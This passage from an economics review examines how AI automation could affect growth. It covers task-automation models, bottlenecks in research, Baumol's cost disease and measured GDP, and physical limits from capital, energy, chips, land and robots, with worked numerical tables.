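If no tasks stay human, output depends only on the amount of capital and its productivity. In the simulation, a dollar of capital initially yields about 40 cents of output a year. The economy invests a fifth of output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, so capital grows by 3% a year. If machines did everything, capital would grow by 11% a year if they were twice as productive and by 27% if they were four times as productive. This rate has no upper limit as long as machines keep improving.

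### When the human share shrinks without reaching zero

In this case there is always some task for people, but a smaller and smaller one. Jones and Tonetti found that growth in income per person settles at

Φn / (1−Φ)

where n is the rate of population growth, provided Φ is below 1. Φ measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. It is the percentage by which income per person eventually rises when total output rises by 1%.

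In their private-business figures, when output rises 1%, research spending also rises 1%. The stock of ideas then rises by only a third of a percent, because ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. Each 1% increase in ideas raises income per person by about 2.9%. Of this, 0.5 points come from better people and the rest from better machines and the automation and investment they lead to. A 1% rise in output therefore raises income per person by about a third of 2.9%, or 0.95%, which makes Φ about 0.95.

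If the population and total output both grow by 1%, income per person rises by 0.95%. That raises total output by another 0.95%, which raises income per person by a further 0.90%, and so on. These increases in income per person (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86 + …) add up to 19%, so when the population grows 1% a year, income per person grows 19% a year. If Φ is above 1, each increase is larger than the one before, the sum is infinite, and growth explodes.

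| Φ | Long-run growth with 1% population growth |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.67 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.95 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 99% |
| 1 or more | no steady rate |

The 19% figure is thus very sensitive to small errors in Φ. For example, the paper lists the parameter that fixes capital's long-run share as 3.46, which would put the share at 41% and Φ at about 1.13, so growth would explode. The next number in the same row, 3.93, gives the 36% share and the Φ of 0.95 that Jones and Tonetti report, so the two numbers seem to be swapped.

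The assumed elasticity, σ, matters just as much. Jones and Tonetti approximate Φ as the sum of the current rate of improvement of people and θ/(1−σ), divided by the 3% growth rate of total output. With θ at 1.7%, Φ is about 1 if σ is 0.3 and 1.3 if σ is 0.5.

The long-run rate also depends on population growth. It would be 9.5% if the population grew at 0.5% a year, and zero if the population were constant, because below Φ = 1 each round of feedback is weaker than the last and something outside the loop has to keep starting new rounds. The formula also assumes a particular pattern in how machines' abilities decline towards the hardest task. Jones and Tonetti constructed other examples in which the human share vanishes, and growth is explosive in only some of them.

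### How soon growth would speed up

The long-run rates are a poor guide to the next few decades. In the private-business version, growth takes until 2075 to rise from 2% to about 2.5%, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth had stayed constant. With Φ just below 1, growth takes a very long time to rise from 2% to 19%.

In the computer version, machines throughout the economy improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, rather than 3.6, and Φ is about 2. Simulated growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti stress that even with such strong feedback, the explosion takes about forty years because the economy first has to automate its weak links.

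They regard the two versions as extremes and think the real transition is likely to be a mix. The computer version already looks too fast in its early years, since it starts at about twice the usual American growth rate. But the numbers in the March 2026 draft may change, and a later version seems to show faster growth. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth in its fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", at 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because of earlier automation than Charles Jones considers.

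### Bottlenecks in research

In Jones and Tonetti's model, research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so AI automates both at the same pace. In practice, research could well be automated faster or slower than the rest. Aghion and colleagues modeled the automation of research separately, assuming that people make all goods but machines can do some of the tasks that produce ideas. With σ below 1, the research tasks that people still do limit the flow of ideas.

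If machines take over a batch of research tasks once and then stop, the economy ends up richer, but its long-run growth rate normally does not change. If they take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining research tasks every year, growth settles at

(θ/(1−σ) + n) / (1−ϕ)

where n is again population growth and ϕ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. A negative ϕ means that discoveries get harder as knowledge accumulates. Take the neutral case, ϕ = 0, with 1% population growth. Without automation, growth is 1% a year. With θ at 1% and σ at 0.5, it is 3%. A fixed number of researchers can act like a growing one because they concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

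The formula assumes that research machines become plentiful relative to researchers' effective labour. That assumption fails if ideas rapidly become harder to find. Jones and Tonetti set ϕ at −2, a value they take from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, 2020). In Aghion and colleagues' equations, this value and the other numbers above make machines the scarce input in research. Growth is then about 0.5% a year, and automating research faster does not raise it.

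Even complete automation of research may not be enough for explosive growth. When machines produce all ideas but people still make the goods, Aghion and colleagues get infinite output in finite time only if ϕ is above zero. If research is slowing because the best ideas are running out, AI can make researchers more capable but, in a fishing analogy, "would not change what is in the pond". If it is slowing because scientists need years to reach the frontier of their fields, AI could overcome the problem by mastering far more of existing knowledge than any person can.

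#### How much AI could speed up a research field

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget could make progress. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at every research task they do. Let s be the share of the budget that now goes to machines, and h the fraction of today's human tasks that people keep. The greatest possible speed-up is

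(1 / (h(1−s)))^(1/(1−σ))

This resembles the formula for infinite automation in the last section, but the exponent is larger because the laboratory can put the money it saves toward the remaining human tasks. With a third of the budget going to machines and σ at 0.5, the limits are as follows.

| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
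| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

The first row may be too generous, since its figure requires microscopes, particle accelerators and laboratory buildings to become infinitely productive as well. If AI can improve only half of the non-human tasks, the limit is 1.44 times. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks, however intelligent it is. If it takes over 60% of them, machines must become about a hundred times more productive to reach that speed-up, while at 80% about ten times is enough. Extending AI to more kinds of work therefore matters more than making it better at a few.

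These are limits on the initial speed-up per dollar. The long-run effect is smaller where further progress gets harder, as Jones thinks it does for economic growth and computer chips.

The evidence for σ = 0.5 comes mainly from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. Every field had an elasticity below 1, and the median was about 0.5. But the study measured how the contributions of different people combine in a team, and machines may combine with people differently. Benjamin Jones also argues more directly that a computer can invert a matrix in a minute when the same task would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. The likely reason, given by Charles Jones, is that people still have to choose which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

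The limits will differ greatly between fields. In mathematics and software design, almost all the work is cognitive, so Benjamin Jones expects that a superintelligent AI could speed up progress enormously. Drug development and particle physics depend on experiments, so they might speed up only modestly. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, solved one important step in drug design without making the whole process much faster.

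#### From faster research to faster growth

Rapid progress in some fields then meets a second bottleneck in the economy itself, which Jones calls the "double bottleneck". If productivity normally grows 1% a year everywhere, and AI makes it grow ten times as fast in industries that account for half of spending, overall growth jumps to 5.5%. But with σ below 1, spending moves towards the slower-growing industries, and growth drifts back to 1%, as in Baumol's model. A lasting tenfold acceleration would require faster research in nearly every field that matters to the economy.

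Much smaller accelerations would still matter. Jones calculates that raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year would make living standards about fifty times higher after 150 years, compared with about fifteen times higher at 1.8%.

Faster research could also weaken the incentive to do it. A firm that invents something profits only until a better invention replaces it. Aghion and colleagues describe an innovation process in which machines do the first step and people do the second. As the machine step becomes instant, each invention is replaced so soon that firms stop paying for the human step, and growth tapers off. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) finds a milder effect. In its model, AI first encourages firms to combine ideas from distant fields, but beyond some level of automation the threat of being replaced can push them back to small improvements.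 Knowledge may still grow faster, because the small improvements come more often, or its growth may rise and then fall. Both results are theoretical, and neither paper estimates the size of the effect in practice.

Bottlenecks do not guarantee that growth stays finite. According to Bazzichi and colleagues, a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and co-authors allows infinite output in finite time despite bottlenecks in research, provided that automation spreads fast enough. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's computer version when the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero, even though people always have something essential to do.

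## Relative prices and shares of spending

In a competitive market, the price of a product follows the cost of making it. A firm that charges much more than its costs loses customers to its rivals, and one that charges less eventually closes. If every industry pays the same wage and one industry's productivity doubles relative to other industries, the relative price of its product halves.

Nicholas Oulton, in *Must the growth rate decline?*, states this as a rule about growth rates:

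rise in a product's price relative to the general price level = productivity growth in the whole economy − productivity growth in that industry

If overall productivity grows 1.5% a year, a service whose productivity never grows becomes 1.5% more expensive each year relative to the average product, and a product whose productivity grows 5% a year becomes 3.5% cheaper. These figures are exact only if all industries use a single input or the same mix of inputs. When wages rise faster than the cost of capital, a labour-intensive product can become more expensive even if its industry has above-average productivity growth. Scarce land, energy costs and legal restrictions can also raise a price regardless of productivity.

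### Fifty years of houses and code

The change in relative spending depends on σ. In Coey's economy of houses and code, productivity grows 4% a year in code and not at all in housing, so the price of code falls 4% a year relative to houses. If σ is 0.5 instead of zero, buyers respond by raising the ratio of code to houses, but only by 2% a year. Spending on code therefore falls 2% a year relative to spending on houses.

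| Year | Price of a house in units of code | Houses built (start = 1) | Code written (start = 1) | Houses' share of spending | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 2.0% |
| 25 | 2.7 | 1.24 | 2.05 | 62% | 1.5% |
| 50 | 7.4 | 1.46 | 3.97 | 73% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 55 | 1.76 | 13.0 | 88% | 0.5% |

In fifty years the quantity of code roughly quadruples, while its share of spending drops from half to 27%. People also get 46% more houses, because workers move from coding to construction. Growth slows less than with fixed proportions, where it fell to 0.5% by year 50. Total output can eventually quadruple, whereas it could only double with fixed proportions.

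Under Oulton's rule, the price of houses relative to the general price level rises by 2% a year at the start but by only 1.1% a year in year 50, because by then house prices make up most of the general price level. This slower rise would therefore not mean that the cost disease was easing.

### Prices and spending in the United States

Nordhaus looked for these patterns in 67 American industries between 1948 and 2001. He found that stagnant industries' relative prices rose, their real output fell relative to that of other industries, and their share of the economy grew. This suggests a σ between 0 and 1. At zero, the stagnant industries' output would have kept pace with the rest, and above 1 their share would have shrunk. The inference is loose because rising incomes may also have changed what people wanted to buy.

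Consumer prices have moved in the same direction more recently. According to *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, American prices for health care, education and childcare rose much faster than consumer prices overall between 1990 and 2020, while clothing, food and televisions became relatively cheaper. Because these products were selected, the comparison is more an illustration of the cost disease than a test of it.

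It is hard to guess which services are stagnant. *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease* (Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi, 2022) calculates labour productivity growth for 37 American service industries since 1947, adjusting for workers' skills. The average for all services was 1.24% a year.

| Service industry | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| Broadcasting and telecommunications | 4.7% |
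| Publishing, including software | 2.9% |
| Performing arts, spectator sports and museums | 1.5% |
| Computer systems design | 0.8% |
| Real estate | 0.7% |
| Education | 0.7% |
| Legal services | 0.4% |
| Hospitals and nursing homes | 0.1% |
| Restaurants and bars | −0.5% |

The performing arts, Baumol's original example, did slightly better than the average service, at least when grouped with sports and museums. Computer systems design did worse than average.

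Computing has remained a small share of the economy even though its quantity has grown enormously. Jones puts information technology's share of American value added at roughly 3 to 4.5% between 1985 and 2025.

A low σ alone would have reduced computing's share of spending much further. If computing became a thousand times cheaper relative to everything else, σ were 0.3, and people used computers only for the same things as before, a 4% share would shrink to about 0.03%. The actual share is about a hundred times larger, presumably because people kept finding new uses for computers. AI's share of spending will likewise depend on how fast it takes over new tasks and how fast its price falls.

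### How chained GDP measures growth

Statisticians cannot add houses to units of code, so they average the growth in the quantity of each product. For each pair of neighbouring years, they weight each product's growth by its average share of spending in the two years, then link the yearly averages into a chain. This is the Törnqvist index, which Duernecker and colleagues use. The official American GDP figures use the Fisher index, which usually gives almost the same result.

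When relative prices change this much, measured growth depends heavily on the choice of weights. In the example with σ at 0.5, chained output after fifty years is 2.1 times its original level. Output valued at year 0 prices is 2.7 times its original level, and its growth never slows from 2% a year, because each extra unit of code still counts for as much as it did when code was scarce. National income grows 4% a year forever if it is measured by the amount of code it could buy, but does not grow at all if it is measured in houses.

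Economists can miss a slowdown in growth if they measure GDP differently in their models than statistical agencies do in real economies. Duernecker and colleagues point out that many models of structural change have a constant growth rate only because they express GDP in units of one product. Growth in the same models slows when GDP is measured the way statistical agencies measure it.

In the example, the slowdown in the index reflects a real slowdown in living standards. At year 0 prices, a family would have needed 2.1 times its original income to be as well off as a family in year 50, which is exactly the chained figure. The two figures no longer match exactly once people's tastes change as they get richer.

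Real GDP also misses some of the gains from new and free products. A new product has no price in the year before it appears, so the index counts its growth only afterwards and leaves out the benefit of its arrival. A free product has no weight in the index, so real GDP does not rise if a free chatbot becomes ten times more useful to people at home. It may rise if the chatbot also makes firms more productive.

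Unmeasured quality is probably the most important measurement problem for stagnant services. If restaurants hire more staff to cook better food, and statisticians count the extra staff but not the better food, productivity appears to fall. This may help explain the negative figure in the table. Duernecker and colleagues tried assuming that half the difference between price increases in slow-improving and fast-improving services came from unmeasured quality. Their projection of American productivity growth over the next seventy years rose from 0.78% to 1.05% a year, and the slowdown within that period became smaller.

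Better measurement would have a limited effect on estimates of productivity growth. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* notes that an error of constant size affects the level of productivity but not its growth rate, and cites several studies in which mismeasurement could not explain weak productivity growth in services. Correcting errors in services sold to other firms would also mostly move growth from one industry to another. If an accounting firm improves faster than the statistics show, its customers received more accounting than was recorded, so their own productivity must have grown more slowly than recorded.

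### The cost to American growth so far

Duernecker and colleagues estimated how much faster productivity would have grown if the mix of industries had never changed. They weighted the actual productivity growth of 63 American industries from 1949 to 2019 by each industry's average share of the economy in 1948–1952. With these fixed weights, total factor productivity (TFP) would have grown 0.81% a year instead of 0.57%, and its level in 2019 would have been 18% higher.

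The effect on labour productivity was smaller, at 0.16 points a year, partly because many slow-improving industries already had high output per worker. A worker who moved into one of them often raised average productivity at first.

The drag on TFP growth was largest in the 1980s, at 0.48 percentage points a year, and was 0.13 points between 2009 and 2019. Nordhaus had found a drag of 0.27 to 0.89 points, depending on the method. Duernecker and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their longer period, which includes the milder recent decades. They also compared the original mix of industries with the actual mix in each year, which gives a smaller drag than Nordhaus's comparison with the final mix.

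### Whether stagnant services take over

Baumol feared that the drag would continue until growth stopped, but Duernecker and colleagues think this is unlikely for the United States. Most of the past drag came from the move from goods to services, and goods had already fallen from 45% of value added in 1947 to 20% in 2019. Future drag depends mainly on what happens within services.

They divide services into a progressive group, whose productivity grew faster than the average for services, and a stagnant group. Productivity grew 2.35% a year in progressive services, 2.05% in goods and 0.33% in stagnant services.

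The price of stagnant services relative to progressive ones rose throughout the period, and faster after about 1970. The stagnant group's share of services spending rose until the 1970s and then levelled off, although if the two groups were complements, it should have grown faster once the price rise sped up. Duernecker and colleagues' explanation is that people want relatively more stagnant services as they get richer, but switch to progressive ones as stagnant services become more expensive. The first effect was stronger before 1970, and the two have roughly cancelled out since then.

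#### The estimated elasticities

Fitting their model to the American data gives a σ of 0.27 between goods and services, so they are strong complements. Between progressive and stagnant services σ is 1.03, so they are very weak substitutes. If the relative price of stagnant services doubled, spending on them would fall by only 2% relative to spending on progressive services. A version of the model with σ set to exactly 1 fits almost as well.

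The authors prefer a value above 1 because of separate household evidence. Using 87,017 observations from the US Consumer Expenditure Survey for 1999–2015, they estimate σ between the two kinds of services at 1.23 or 1.51, depending on the controls. They warn that household and national figures need not agree, because their demand equations do not aggregate exactly across different households.

In the survey, a household with 10% more income also spends about 8% more on goods, 10 to 11% more on progressive services, and 11 to 12% more on stagnant ones. Spending therefore shifts only modestly from progressive to stagnant services as income rises. If these patterns held at much higher incomes, a tenfold rise in income at unchanged prices would raise the ratio of stagnant to progressive spending by 5% to 41%, and would roughly double spending on services as a whole relative to goods.

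#### The simulated future

When σ between the two kinds of services is above 1, a very stagnant sector cannot take over the economy in this model, however strongly demand for it rises with income. Slower productivity growth makes the sector's relative price rise faster, so people switch away from it faster. It also holds back incomes, which weakens demand for luxuries. Below some positive rate of productivity growth, the stagnant sector's share of services shrinks towards zero. Above that rate its share grows, but the sector is then improving fast enough to keep the economy growing.

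The fitted model seems close to the dividing line, so the mix of services barely changes. Stagnant services made up 59% of the services sector in 1947 and would make up 60% in 2089. If productivity in each sector keeps growing as it did in 1999–2019, overall growth slows from 0.81% a year in 2019–2039 to 0.74% in 2069–2089. If stagnant services stop improving, growth slows from 0.73% to 0.65%.

Duernecker and colleagues compare this decline with the past drag of 0.16 points, but the past figure is the average growth lost to a changing mix of industries, while the future one is the fall in growth between two periods. Comparing the simulated average of 0.78% with the 0.82% growth of the first decade gives a rough like-for-like figure for the future drag of about 0.04 points a year. This supports their conclusion more strongly than their own comparison does.

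The finding that services are substitutes is less secure. With services split into six industries instead of two groups, every elasticity parameter comes out between 0 and 1. The method requires all of them to be on the same side of 1, so this version could not have combined complementary goods with substitutable services. Growth stays well above zero but falls from 0.87% to 0.73%, twice the decline in the main version.

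Europe's prospects look worse. In *Structural Change and Productivity Growth in Europe*, Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez (2021) divide services into nine industries and find that structural change lowered annual productivity growth in 14 EU countries by about 0.4 percentage points after 1970, out of a total of 2%. They project a further loss of about 0.35 points a year over ten years, because stagnant services there keep growing as a share of the economy. For the United States, they too find almost no future effect. They mention a 2020 study by Ali Sen that divided services into only two groups and found the drag fading in Europe as well, so the projected drag may depend as much on how services are grouped as on the country.

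#### A much wider productivity gap

These estimates come from decades in which productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year faster in progressive services than in stagnant ones. AI could widen that gap considerably, and the value of σ would then matter far more. Suppose an economy consists only of services, 40% of spending goes to the progressive group, and productivity growth rises to 10% a year in that group but stays at 0.33% in the stagnant group. The economy initially grows 4.2% a year. The outcomes after fifty years, ignoring the effect of income on tastes, are as follows.

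| σ between the two groups | Progressive group's share of spending | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.9% |
| 1.03 | 43% | 4.5% |
| 1.23 | 67% | 6.8% |
| 1.51 | 89% | 8.9% |

The national estimate of 1.03 would be enough to prevent Baumol's slowdown in this example. But it describes how households choose between broad kinds of services, and is weak evidence about the tasks within each service. A hospital cannot replace its nurses with more broadband, even though a family can eat out less and spend more on streaming.

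Asymptotic stagnancy can also turn a progressive service into a stagnant one. Duernecker and colleagues found that 11 of the 37 service industries went from progressive to stagnant between the first and second halves of the period they studied, while only four went the other way. Their simulation holds each group's productivity growth constant, so it does not allow for further shifts of this kind.

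### Services that firms buy

Baumol's model assumes that people consume the output of both sectors. But many services, such as accounting and advertising, go mainly to other firms, and Oulton showed that this can reverse Baumol's result. As an example, one economy produces cars and haircuts, and another produces cars and business services that only carmakers buy. In both economies, TFP grows 2% a year in carmaking and 0.5% in the service.

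| Share of workers in the service | Growth with haircuts | Growth with business services |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 60% | 1.1% | 2.3% |

Workers who become hairdressers leave the fast-improving part of the economy, but those who move into business services still help make cars, so the 2% improvement in carmaking also applies to their work. The slow improvement in the service itself adds to that 2%, and it adds more as the service grows.

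This requires the service's productivity to be growing at least a little. Oulton estimated that the shift towards finance and business services raised British TFP growth by about 0.08 percentage points a year between 1979 and 1995, whereas Baumol's model would have implied a loss. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* accepts this reasoning but cites a 2019 study by Hartwig and Krämer, who found that TFP in business services had fallen in the six large economies they examined. If so, the growth of these services would have slowed the economy. Oulton suspects that the negative figures are measurement errors, but the article argues that small firms doing cleaning, repairs and training may really have become less productive. Settling the disagreement would require better data on what such services produce.

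AI could make the dispute about past data less important by raising productivity in legal work, accounting and programming. Whether growth then stays high depends on another of Oulton's conditions. Workers move into business services only if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between those services and customers' own labour is above 1. If σ is below 1, the services make up a smaller share of customers' costs as they get cheaper.

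Suppose business services employ 20% of workers and their productivity growth jumps to 10% a year, while productivity growth in carmaking stays at 2%. Overall growth immediately rises to 4%. If σ is 0.5, fifty years later business services employ only 2% of workers and overall growth has fallen back to 2.2%.

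## Physical capital, energy and land as limits

The scarce input in earlier sections was human work that improved slowly or not at all. Even if machines did all the work, the economy would still need chips, electricity, minerals and land. Slow construction mainly delays growth, while a slow step in making capital goods lowers its rate. Only an essential input in fixed supply can stop growth permanently.

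### Capital that takes time to build

Suppose factories and data centres take three years to build in an economy that grows 5% a year, with a third of income going to capital. Firms fund each building three years before it opens, when the economy is smaller, so they have about 14% less capital per dollar of output than if construction were instant. In a standard growth model, output is then about 7% lower at every date, equivalent to a delay of eighteen months, but still grows 5% a year.

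If machines do all the work, a construction lag also reduces the growth rate, because each generation of machines has to wait before it can help build the next. In an earlier example, an all-machine economy grew 27% a year with machines four times as productive as today's. A two-year construction lag would cut that to about 17%. If machine productivity then doubled again, growth would rise to 30% despite the lag. But a fixed lag rules out infinite output at a finite date if every round of improvement has to wait for it, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period.

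While a shortage of this kind lasts, the owners of existing equipment and the makers of scarce parts earn unusually high profits. These profits pay for new capacity, which eventually brings profits back down.

### Capital goods with a slow step

A capital good can show asymptotic stagnancy. Suppose a small data centre costs $100,000, with $60,000 going to chips and $40,000 to the building, wiring and grid connection. Chips get 30% cheaper each year, while the other costs stay the same. The total cost falls 18% in the first year but less than 2% in the tenth, by which time chips account for only 4% of it.

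Cheaper capital raises growth because the same investment buys more of it. If capital's share of income is constant,

growth of income per person = (TFP growth + capital share × yearly fall in capital's relative price) / (1 − capital share)

With 1% annual growth in total factor productivity and a capital share of 40%, income per person grows 3.7% a year if capital gets 3% cheaper each year, but 1.7% if its price stops falling. Firms can still buy as much capital as they can afford, so growth slows but does not stop.

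A growing share of spending on capital goes to whoever performs the slow step. If many people can learn to do that step, more of them do it and they earn ordinary wages. If the step needs people and their number cannot grow, it becomes a human bottleneck like those described in earlier sections.

### Factors that investment cannot multiply

Now suppose machines do all the labour, but production also needs a fixed factor such as land, which always receives a share γ of total costs. The earlier formula g/(1−β) then applies, with γ in place of 1−β, the share of tasks done by people. In the long run,

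growth = TFP growth / γ

If TFP grows 1% a year and the fixed factor's share, γ, is 5%, output eventually grows 20% a year. Long-run growth is very fast when this share is small, but the economy takes a long time to reach that rate. The table assumes 1% TFP growth and the same investment rate, wear and initial output per dollar of capital as the earlier all-machine example.

| Fixed factor's cost share (γ) | Growth at the start | After 50 years | In the long run |
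|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9% | 7.4% | 20% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 6.1% | 10% |
| 20% | 3.4% | 4.3% | 5% |
| 30% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

If TFP stopped growing, output would eventually reach a ceiling. Under the table's assumptions, the ceiling would be about 6.6 times initial output if γ is 20%, but about 7,500 times if γ is 5%. Both ceilings are permanent, but the higher one would hardly matter for a very long time.

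Landowners in this economy receive a constant share of income, so their rents grow as fast as output. The owners of machines receive the rest of the income.

The fixed factor's share of income stays constant only if σ between it and everything else is 1. If σ is well below 1, the fixed factor is a strong complement, and extra machines soon add almost nothing. Growth then falls to the rate at which the fixed factor can be used more efficiently. If output per acre can rise by 1% a year, output grows 1% a year, compared with 20% in the first row of the table. As machines improve, the fixed factor's owners receive a growing share of income, and eventually nearly all of it. If σ is above 1, their share shrinks instead, and the fixed factor no longer limits growth.

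A small cost share today does not show that land or energy will be unimportant. An input with a 5% share could be compatible with 20% or 1% growth, depending on how easily the economy can do without more of it.

### Fixed factors and investment costs in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a simulation of the world economy that includes all three kinds of limit. Spending on AI buys computing power and better software, which automate a growing fraction of tasks. Tasks combine with physical capital and a fixed factor to produce output. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6 by default, but between the fixed factor and everything else it is 1, so the fixed factor can never be a strong complement.

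Users can set the fixed factor's share anywhere from zero to 30%. The default is zero, so land and natural resources do not limit production unless users change it. Because the model also holds TFP constant outside AI, the formula above implies that with any share above zero, growth eventually fades once hardware and software reach the maximum efficiency the model allows. Only a small contribution from population growth remains.

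Investing quickly costs extra. With the default setting for ordinary capital, adding 10% to the stock in a year costs 5% more than the normal price, and doubling it costs 50% more. (The paper's appendix says that an economy spending as much as its entire capital stock in one year would lose about 70% of the money to these costs. By the paper's own equation, it would lose 27%.)

Costs rise more steeply for computing because chip factories take about two years to build and depend on specialised equipment. The computing stock also loses about 30% of its capacity each year as chips fail or become obsolete. All these costs depend on how fast the stock grows, not its current size, so they slow its expansion but don't limit how large it can eventually become.

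*GATE* limits usable computing because computers turn electricity into heat that the planet has to get rid of. It assumes that computers can use at most 1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth, or about 14 million terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. This is nearly 30,000 times what data centres used in 2025.

Epoch AI lists several bottlenecks that the model leaves out:

- laws that could stop AI from doing certain jobs, such as a judge's
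- the difference between physical and cognitive tasks
- shortages of training data
- steps in training that computers cannot carry out in parallel
- goods that people want in combination, some of them much harder to automate than others

The first release therefore probably understates the obstacles to growth. But it also holds TFP constant, which lowers its growth estimates because AI cannot speed up research in general. Epoch AI left that effect out partly because it often made growth explosive. It expects a version with AI-driven research to need explicit limits on energy, heat and raw materials.

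### Scarce materials and slowing chip progress

Restrepo's model has no fixed factor, so doubling labour and computing doubles output. In a comment on the model titled *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that rare earth minerals and other scarce inputs could limit growth even if AI can do all human work. They argue that Restrepo's results require AI to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour.

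This objection is correct in theory, but its practical importance depends on the cost share and σ, and the comment estimates neither. Minerals are also less fixed than land, since miners can find new deposits, recyclers can recover old material and engineers can design around a scarce element.

The other physical limit they raise is the slowing improvement of chips. In the figures they reproduce, ordinary processors' performance per dollar rose 48% a year from 1994 to 2004, 29% a year from 2004 to 2008, and only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. AI chips have kept improving for longer, but manufacturers are approaching the scale of single atoms, and Thompson and colleagues expect further miniaturisation to become increasingly expensive. Better algorithms could compensate until they too reach theoretical limits, after which doubling the computing would double the cost.

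Their own data on AI are more favourable than the figures for ordinary processors. Between 2014 and 2023, more efficient hardware improved language models as much as a 45-fold increase in computing would have, or about 53% a year. Better algorithms were equivalent to a further 22,000-fold increase. Progress in AI hardware therefore showed no sign of slowing up to 2023, although some of the gains came from specialising chips for AI, which cannot continue indefinitely.

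*GATE* assumes that hardware could become 100,000 times more cost-effective than in 2025 before reaching its limit, with a range from 1,000 to ten million times. Even if progress stopped much sooner, companies could keep buying chips. Growth would slow once chips stopped getting cheaper, as it does when the price of any capital good stops falling, but this would not cap growth.

### Electricity, grids and chip supply in 2026

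The International Energy Agency projected in its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* that data centres would use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). They used 485 TWh in 2025. Even 1,000 TWh would be only about 3% of the world's electricity demand, so AI is unlikely to exhaust the world's energy soon.

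Getting the electricity to where companies need it is harder. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports, citing the same *Outlook*, that 93 large AI data centres under construction will need about 50 gigawatts (GW), as much as Great Britain uses at its peak. A data centre takes two or three years to build, while a new high-voltage line or substation takes roughly twice as long.

More than 2,500 GW of projects worldwide are waiting for a grid connection, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report*. Many are solar farms, batteries and other projects that would add to supply. Annual grid spending, now about $400 billion, would have to rise by about half by 2030 to keep up.

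Some data-centre developers are trying to avoid the wait by generating their own electricity from gas. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, they have to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs, because its demand varies and the supply has to be reliable. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, so turbines are scarce too, and building a private power station may not save time.

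AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind that sits next to the processor, and the IEA expects it to remain scarce until at least the end of 2027. Manufacturers also lack capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the IEA, includes a timeline of bottlenecks that extends only to about six years. It covers memory, packaging, turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines.

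| Shortage | What would relieve it | Temporary or lasting? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and chip packaging | New factories | Temporary, probably a few years |
| Gas turbines and transformers | More manufacturing capacity | Temporary, probably several years |
| Grid connections | New lines and substations | Temporary, unless planning law blocks them |
| Minerals | New mines, recycling, substitutes | Unclear; depends on the mineral |
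| Cheaper chips | A new way to make chips | Possibly lasting |
| Capacity to shed waste heat | Nothing on Earth | Lasting, but distant |

The forecasts also fit a pattern of delay. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article by a reviewer of the agency's 2025 report, notes that the report projected 945 TWh for 2030 and that the IEA raised the figure only to 950 TWh a year later. Investment had boomed in the meantime, but the IEA concluded that bottlenecks had made the fastest near-term scenarios less likely. It also thinks demand could exceed its projections after 2030, once investment has relieved those bottlenecks.

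Investors seem to hold a similar view. The IEA finds that the valuations of makers of turbines and electrical equipment, and of some nuclear firms and energy startups, have become more closely tied to AI since ChatGPT appeared. The energy sector as a whole has had no such boost. This pattern fits a shortage of equipment lasting a few years rather than a shortage of energy itself, although share prices are weak evidence about an economy several decades from now.

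Suitable sites may be scarcer than land in general. According to Kauf, 19 of 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people.

### The supply of robots

Robots are capital goods, so their supply can grow as long as someone can build more of them. The growth rate depends on how much work it takes to make a robot compared with how much work the robot then does. Suppose robots do every step, from mining the metal to final assembly, half of all robots are making more robots, and a fifth wear out each year. If it takes one year of a robot's work to make a new one, the number of robots grows 30% a year. If it takes two years, the number grows only 5% a year, and if it takes more than two and a half, the number falls.

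Reliable values for these quantities are hard to find. Epoch AI left the distinction between physical and cognitive tasks out of *GATE* partly because it lacked good measurements of what physical tasks are worth and how robots would perform them. It is therefore much less clear for robots than for transformers or memory whether a shortage would be temporary or a lasting bottleneck.

If people had to keep doing all the physical work, growth in Bara's model would depend on σ between physical and cognitive work. If σ is 1 and each kind of work accounts for half of income, output grows at half the growth rate of computing plus half the rate at which physical labour grows and improves. With computing growing about 20% a year and physical labour unchanged, the economy would grow about 10% a year. If σ were below 1, growth would instead fall towards the rate at which physical labour grows and improves.

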